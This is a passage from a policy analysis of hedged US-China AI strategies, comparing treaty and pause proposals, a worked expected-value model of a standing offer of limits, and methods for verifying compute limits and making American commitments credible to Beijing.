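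In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes something similar for a single company. One leading laboratory would stop capabilities research and move those staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause in whatever way suited its teams, and resume training if nobody else paused.

Irving thinks a conditional pause may be no easier to get than an ordinary one, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are responding. Companies don't usually act on such evidence. Governments would have the same difficulty, especially if Chinese laboratories slowed because they lacked chips and Beijing presented this as restraint.

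### Limits that start at a threshold

Some proposals would let the United States and China keep developing AI until it reached an agreed level of danger. The best known is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Its signatories, which would have to include both countries, would promise to halt unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would judge when AI had reached that point.

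Neither side has to give up anything when it signs, so a willing China could accept without first falling behind. The treaty might therefore be easier to sign, but it might also be harder to keep, because the leading country would have to give up the most when the time came and might dispute the finding. A determined China could also sign, since it would give up nothing at first, and then break the treaty just when a violation would be most dangerous.

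In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, similarly proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

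Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the use of perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

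Kaplan's objections matter more if China takes part. American companies could perhaps agree on an imperfect measure and revise it when someone gamed it, but two governments that distrust each other would argue over every revision. There is also no agreement on what to measure. Leicht lists model capabilities, compute use, and how companies divide resources between serving customers and building new systems.

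A ceiling on capability would also hold back American companies first. They would have to wait until they could show that their safeguards were good enough, while Chinese companies caught up. Beijing would therefore not be agreeing to permanent second place. Americans who value the lead would object for the same reason. If China secretly went past the ceiling, the United States would have lost much of its lead by the time it found out.

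### Benefits for those who join, and pressure without an offer

Chips for Peace, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is closer to Amodei's original strategy, and its name also recalls Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and use their control of the chip supply to keep non-members from undercutting them.

To join, a country would have to accept safety regulation that also binds the founding members. A Communist Party that wanted limits on AI could accept this more easily than Amodei's 2024 bargain, and could do so without first losing the race. But the members would decide who had complied, and Beijing might see the arrangement as another exclusive bloc. If China stayed out, it would face much the same chip controls as it does today.

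The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department arms control official, recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. The official thinks AI is too important to leave off the agenda, but that Beijing has little willingness to make strong commitments on AI safety or keep them. This approach protects the lead well. But it includes no offer of limits, so if China were willing to accept them, the United States would miss the chance for a deal unless Beijing proposed one first.

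The next table compares the plans that do contain some kind of offer.

| Plan | What China would get | When restraint begins | If China refuses | Error it guards against least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Coordination on safety, on unspecified terms | Democracies slow down first, by no more than their lead | Chip controls continue | First |
| Goldstein and Salib | A mutual deal without permanent second place | When both sides agree | The United States throttles China | First, if the threat hardens Beijing |
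| Lifland | A mutual slowdown | With an American pause before the talks | American development resumes slowly | Second |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits for following the members' rules | When a country joins | Members restrict chips | First |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The same halt for both countries | When AI comes close to escaping control | The race continues | Second |
| Altman and Brockman | A chance to catch up, if its companies joined | At each limit on capability | American companies decide whether to go on alone | Second |

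### What a standing offer is worth

The earlier worked example compared only an early agreement and the entente strategy. With a willing China, the early agreement was worth 95 points and the entente strategy 56. With a determined China, they were worth 20 and 46.4 points, respectively.

Now suppose the coalition keeps building its lead but also makes a specific offer of limits, and a willing China accepts 70% of the time. If it refuses, the coalition continues with the entente strategy. The hedged strategy is then worth:

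0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 56 = 83.3

A determined China refuses. Suppose that making the offer and keeping it open costs the coalition 3 points of lost lead, which leaves 46.4 − 3 = 43.4. If *w* is again the probability that China is willing, the hedged strategy beats the entente strategy when:

83.3*w* + 43.4(1 − *w*) > 56*w* + 46.4(1 − *w*)

This is true when *w* is above about 10%. Early agreement beats the hedged strategy only when *w* is above about 67%. In the earlier comparison, an official who puts *w* at 20% should choose the entente strategy. With the third option available, the same official should make the offer, which raises the expected value from about 48 to about 51.

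Even the 67% figure is too favorable to early agreement, because the example assumes that a willing China always signs. If early talks also succeeded only 70% of the time, and failure led to a rivalry with no later offer, early agreement would be worth about 76 with a willing China. The hedged strategy would then be better whatever China wanted.

These results depend on what the offer costs and how likely China is to accept it.

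| Assumption | Hedged strategy beats the entente strategy above | Early agreement beats the hedged strategy above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | about 10% | about 67% |
| The offer costs 10 points, not 3 | about 27% | about 58% |
| A willing China accepts 30% of the time, not 70% | about 20% | about 46% |
| A determined China accepts 20% of the time and cheats | about 22% | about 62% |

The second row is closer to Lifland's plan, since the United States would pause before it knew the answer. The third might fit Amodei's, because a willing China has less reason to accept if it expects the chip controls to continue. If a willing China accepted only 10% of the time, the hedged strategy would never be the best of the three. An offer that China is unlikely to accept is therefore worth very little, even when making it loses only 3 points.

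### Whether slowing down helps China

Hawkish critics think pacing would sacrifice much more than 3 points. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan would damage both efforts. Amodei wants models tested before release and owners able to withdraw those that go wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that millions of people have downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI.

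This is a fair criticism of rules that apply only to American companies. If those rules kept American open-weight models off the market, Chinese ones would probably replace many of them, whatever China's leaders thought about superintelligence. But the criticism doesn't apply to a mutual limit, under which China would slow down as well.

The danger to the lead in frontier models is easier to exaggerate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as a "fast follow". Beijing expects to take about ten years to catch up in chip production, accepts that its models may lag until then, and hopes to lead in applying AI in industry. If that is right, a few months of American caution would not win the race for China. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in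 other ways. He supports three bills that Amodei backs as a way to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The charge is stronger against a long unilateral pause. Amodei agrees with the hawks on this, while Lifland would accept more risk to gain more time for safety work.

### Problems that hedged strategies share

These plans use chip controls for two conflicting purposes. In May 2026, Anthropic presented tighter controls as a way to secure a commanding lead. In September, Amodei recommended much the same controls as part of a plan for slowing down safely. Washington can't offer to lift the controls if it intends to keep them whatever China does. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration tied its controls to an offer of mutual limits, so Beijing has had no way to get them lifted by agreeing to restraint.

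Washington could keep its controls on military uses and chipmaking machines while offering to relax limits on some chips or on rented compute. This would give China something to gain but shorten the lead. Amodei is unlikely to support it because he strongly opposes selling chips to China.

A government that expects a refusal can also use an offer as cover for racing. It can propose limits, blame Beijing when the talks fail and carry on with more public support, as many people suspected Reagan of doing with the zero option. Some Chinese officials draw a darker lesson from this history. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a columnist's conversation in Beijing about how Washington and Moscow spent more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 working towards cooperation on nuclear weapons. The columnist's counterpart replied that things had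 ended badly for the Soviets. One remark can't represent Chinese opinion, but it suggests that even a sincere offer modelled on Cold War arms control could make Chinese officials fear that they would lose by accepting.

The worked example also assumes that making the offer does little harm. Washington might relax its controls to keep the talks alive, or companies might slow down because they expected a treaty. A president who offered limits would certainly be accused of helping China. If China took years to accept, the offer would be worth less than 95 points, because the two countries would already have run part of the risk of racing. Other countries could be harmed too. The letter in The Straits Times that criticised Amodei's language warned that Western governments already anxious about future dominance were unlikely to respond to talk of a Chinese threat in the way he hoped.

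The least demanding proposal comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. American companies could keep working at full speed during these preparations, so misjudging China's intentions would do little harm at that stage. Washington would still have to decide whether to make an offer, and on what terms.

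## Steps that could make an offer believable

The later offer of limits has to overcome both Washington's doubt that China would keep to them and Beijing's doubt that the United States would keep its promises once it was far ahead. Most technical proposals are about catching countries that cheat, which helps with Washington's doubt but doesn't resolve Beijing's.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

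*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed designs for inspections. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The limit is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

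| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the maximum computation. The draft sets the maximum low partly because methods keep improving, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

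Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Each country would have 120 days to move chips into declared facilities if they belong to a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would give inspectors a register of these chips, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

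At each site, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. They could also rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. Each country would accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the draft requires an executive council to consent to them, and the council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch objected to a similar veto over punishments in 1946. The draft partly makes up for the veto by allowing countries to sabotage a project, or attack it as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is aimed at superintelligence.

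Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres too, so the draft addresses each country's fear that the other has a secret project. It protects less against a country that leaves openly. That country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but it might refuse if it had a decisive lead.

### How ready the inspection methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control chips. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring and trade data. But engineers are still researching several of the methods most needed for a treaty, including on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into the hardware.

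Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2027, they would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari also estimates that chipmaking, now concentrated in a few companies, could become less so between 2032 and 2036, which could make it harder to force manufacturers to adopt these methods. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because engineers might add the devices to existing chips within a year or two of developing them. Until then, the draft relies on people inside data centres.

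Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering with the hardware leaves evidence, because a government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is a secret weakness inserted during design or manufacturing. Beijing has particular reason to worry about this because American companies design most of the leading chips.

Finding hidden chips may be the hardest part of inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, detection will fail before the other parts of an inspection system. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The next table compares this threshold with the draft treaty's estimates of how quickly a hidden cluster could break the ban.

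| Hidden cluster, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Possibly very difficult |

A cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore break the ban in under two weeks. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants to find it. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Intelligence agencies presumably know more.

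Waiting makes hidden AI projects harder to detect. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years. A coalition that spent those years extending its lead would then have to enforce its deal against much smaller hidden projects.

Counting chips also doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and finds that some are not ready. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI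 has no equivalent test for future harm. Limits on compute should therefore be easier to enforce than the capability limits Altman and Brockman proposed.

The two governments could test their verification methods before agreeing to any limits. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped bring into force a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, which the two countries had signed in 1974 but did not ratify until 1990. In an AI version, each country could hide a harmless training run in one of its own data centres and see whether the other's inspectors found it.

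### Handing over benefits in advance

The simplest way to answer Beijing's doubt is to deliver some benefits before China stops competing. China would not have to trust the United States to deliver benefits it already had, as long as the Americans couldn't take them back. China would keep any medical discoveries, safety methods and model weights it received, but the United States could cut off rented access. Chips fall in between, because they keep working after a quarrel but need replacing within a few years.

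Washington's risk is that China would take the benefits and keep racing. Delivering the benefits in instalments would reduce that risk. If a package worth 100 points came in ten equal parts, each after inspectors had confirmed a step, China could gain only about 10 points by taking one part and then cheating. After the last instalment, the coalition would have nothing left to withhold, so a deal would also need a continuing benefit, such as a supply of chips. That would bring back some of Beijing's doubt.

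*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests soft commitments to share benefits and describes hard ones as probably technically infeasible. It is difficult to write enforceable terms for sharing the products of AI that nobody has built, but easier to write them for goods that already exist. The MIRI draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between members and of denial for sales to outsiders, so China would get legal access to chips by joining. The US government could license these sales without any new technology, but it would lose part of its advantage in compute.

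Brundage and Werner propose a cheaper gesture, in which the United States would pay to fix security flaws in open-source software used around the world. The fixes would benefit China without making its AI more capable. They would also benefit American companies, so Beijing might not see paying for them as much of a sacrifice.

### A jointly owned laboratory

The two countries could build advanced AI together. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that this makes more sense than disarmament, because countries that give up frontier AI also give up its medical and economic benefits. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could in theory let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. But a simple promise to swap models would not be credible, since either country could share an inferior model and keep its best one secret.

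An alternative proposal is to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments channel their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally so that neither could run many more copies of the shared model than the other.

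A joint laboratory would ease much of Beijing's doubt, because Chinese researchers would help to build the model and China would have its own copy. But it would work only while nobody had a better laboratory, so Washington and Beijing would each have to keep their own companies behind the joint project. Each would want inspectors to check for secret rivals, which means the laboratory would still depend on the methods for finding hidden chips.

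The United States would also give up its lead in models and much of its compute. If it has nine units of compute for every one that China has, as Parrack estimates, equality would require it to hand over four, leaving each country with five, or wait while China built eight more. No such laboratory exists, and the American restrictions and spying allegations of November 2026 make one unlikely soon.

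### Chips that someone else can withhold

A promise is more believable if the country making it would lose something valuable by breaking it. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its word. One version would place American AI chips in a country over which Washington had little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

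They identify three problems:

- If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. Chips avoid this, because they can stay in escrow indefinitely while American companies use them.
- The deposit would matter less as AI made the United States richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
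- A country with overwhelming military power might take its assets back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying them at the first sign of an attack.

Given the nine-to-one ratio, the deposit might have to be very large. If the United States kept half its chips abroad and lost all of those, it would still have four and a half times as much compute as China. For that loss to leave the two countries equal, it would have to keep eight-ninths of its chips abroad.

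Scher and colleagues discuss two other ways to penalise leaving an agreement, though their draft requires neither. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Both methods would deter each side from breaking the deal, so they could address both doubts.

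However, Ansari rates control shared by several parties as speculative and expects countries to resist remote shutdowns as a threat to their sovereignty. Beijing showed such concerns in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be secretly tracked or switched off. Washington would surely object just as strongly to a Chinese switch in American data centres, especially since a hacker might be able to use it.

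### Putting limits into law

Laws and treaties could reassure Beijing that the next president would not simply cancel the deal. A ratified treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so it shows broader agreement than a president's promise. But the United States ratified the INF Treaty and still left it in 2019. Congress could make an AI treaty harder to leave by passing a law like the one it passed in 2023, which bars presidents from withdrawing from NATO without Senate approval or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court.

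Congress could also restrict the use of AI to attack another country, but existing law leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Presidents have used limited force without asking Congress, on the understanding that they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Patell and Guest note that the Obama administration avoided the 60-day limit in Libya by arguing that its air strikes did not amount to "hostilities".

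A new law could have similar gaps. One bill that Congress did not pass covered combat by members of the armed forces if the fighting lasted more than a week or the president expected it to. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Beijing would also want limits on covert operations, given that Amodei wants democracies to be able to undermine autocracies from within. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about such operations, but can sometimes inform only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions. That would make it harder to hide a covert campaign against the Party from Congress, though Congress might still support one.

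Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers could do this now, but training doesn't always make models follow their specifications, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its restrictions.

### Slowing down where China can see it

The United States could also slow its AI development before asking China for anything. This would shrink the American lead, so Beijing would have less to fear. The sacrifice alone would prove little to Beijing, because the loss would be the same whether or not the United States later kept its word.

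China would need to see that the slowdown was real. It can't easily confirm that Anthropic is waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, or that the company isn't keeping a better model private. It could more easily confirm that a large data centre had shut down, because power use is visible from outside and inspectors could check that the chips stayed off.

A shutdown needs no new technology, but it can greatly reduce the American lead. If all the leading American laboratories stopped for three months while China continued at full speed, a three-month lead would disappear and an eight-month lead would shrink by about 40%. The shutdown would not show whether China would stop too, so Washington would want a fixed end date.

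### Whether these steps give away the lead

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. They still prefer it to a race because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who considers Chinese dominance the greater danger could reasonably disagree.

How much inspectors could leak depends on what they see. Power meters and cameras outside the racks of chips reveal little about how a model works. Training code reveals much more, and the draft would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data with them, but they could leak what they remembered.

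Under the draft, inspections might do limited damage, because both countries would have stopped frontier training and would be using approved methods. But under the later offer, if China stopped while American companies continued, Chinese inspectors in American laboratories would see the methods that kept the United States ahead. That would give China more reason to want inspections and the United States more reason to refuse them.

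Another objection to sharing models is that the Party could use them for surveillance and propaganda, which the entente strategy is partly meant to prevent. The coalition could share medical discoveries instead, but these would not protect China from American military dominance.

Patell and Guest reply that restraint serves American interests if it makes a preventive war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Goldstein and Salib go further and want both countries to have the same model so that neither can dominate the other. These replies are persuasive if an American lead might provoke China to attack, but weaker if China is determined to race, because it could use whatever it received to pull ahead.

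### What has to come before a decisive lead

Several of these steps lose much of their value if the coalition waits until it has won.

| Step | Doubt it mainly answers | Ready now | If it begins only after a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections in China | Washington's | Partly | Still useful, because the coalition can insist on them |
| Inspections in the United States | Beijing's | Partly | China might detect a violation but be unable to respond |
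| Benefits in advance | Beijing's | Yes, for existing goods | Possible, but China has little to offer in return |
| Joint laboratory | Beijing's | No | The leader would have to give up its advantage |
| Chips held abroad | Beijing's | Partly | The leader might recapture or replace them |
| Mutual off-switches | Both | No | The leader would have little reason to install them |
| Laws and treaties | Beijing's | Yes, if Congress agrees | China would depend on American courts and voters |
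| Visible slowing | Beijing's | Yes | A short delay would barely affect the lead |

Inspectors would also have to monitor chip factories, because the leader could otherwise install off-switches early and later make chips without them. The MIRI draft provides for this and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Factory inspections are practical while only a few companies can make advanced chips, but they would become harder as more countries learned to make them.

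The entente strategy faces a difficult timetable. If on-chip controls take five and a half to eight years and the coalition can hope for a lead of two years at most, engineers have to start work on the controls well before the coalition is ready to make its offer. Chinese engineers would also have to take part, or Beijing would have little reason to trust the controls.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments proceed gradually, starting with joint declarations and research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs, and they would test inspections before accepting limits. The AI Dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 cover part of the early work, but neither government has announced advance notice of training runs or a joint test of inspections.
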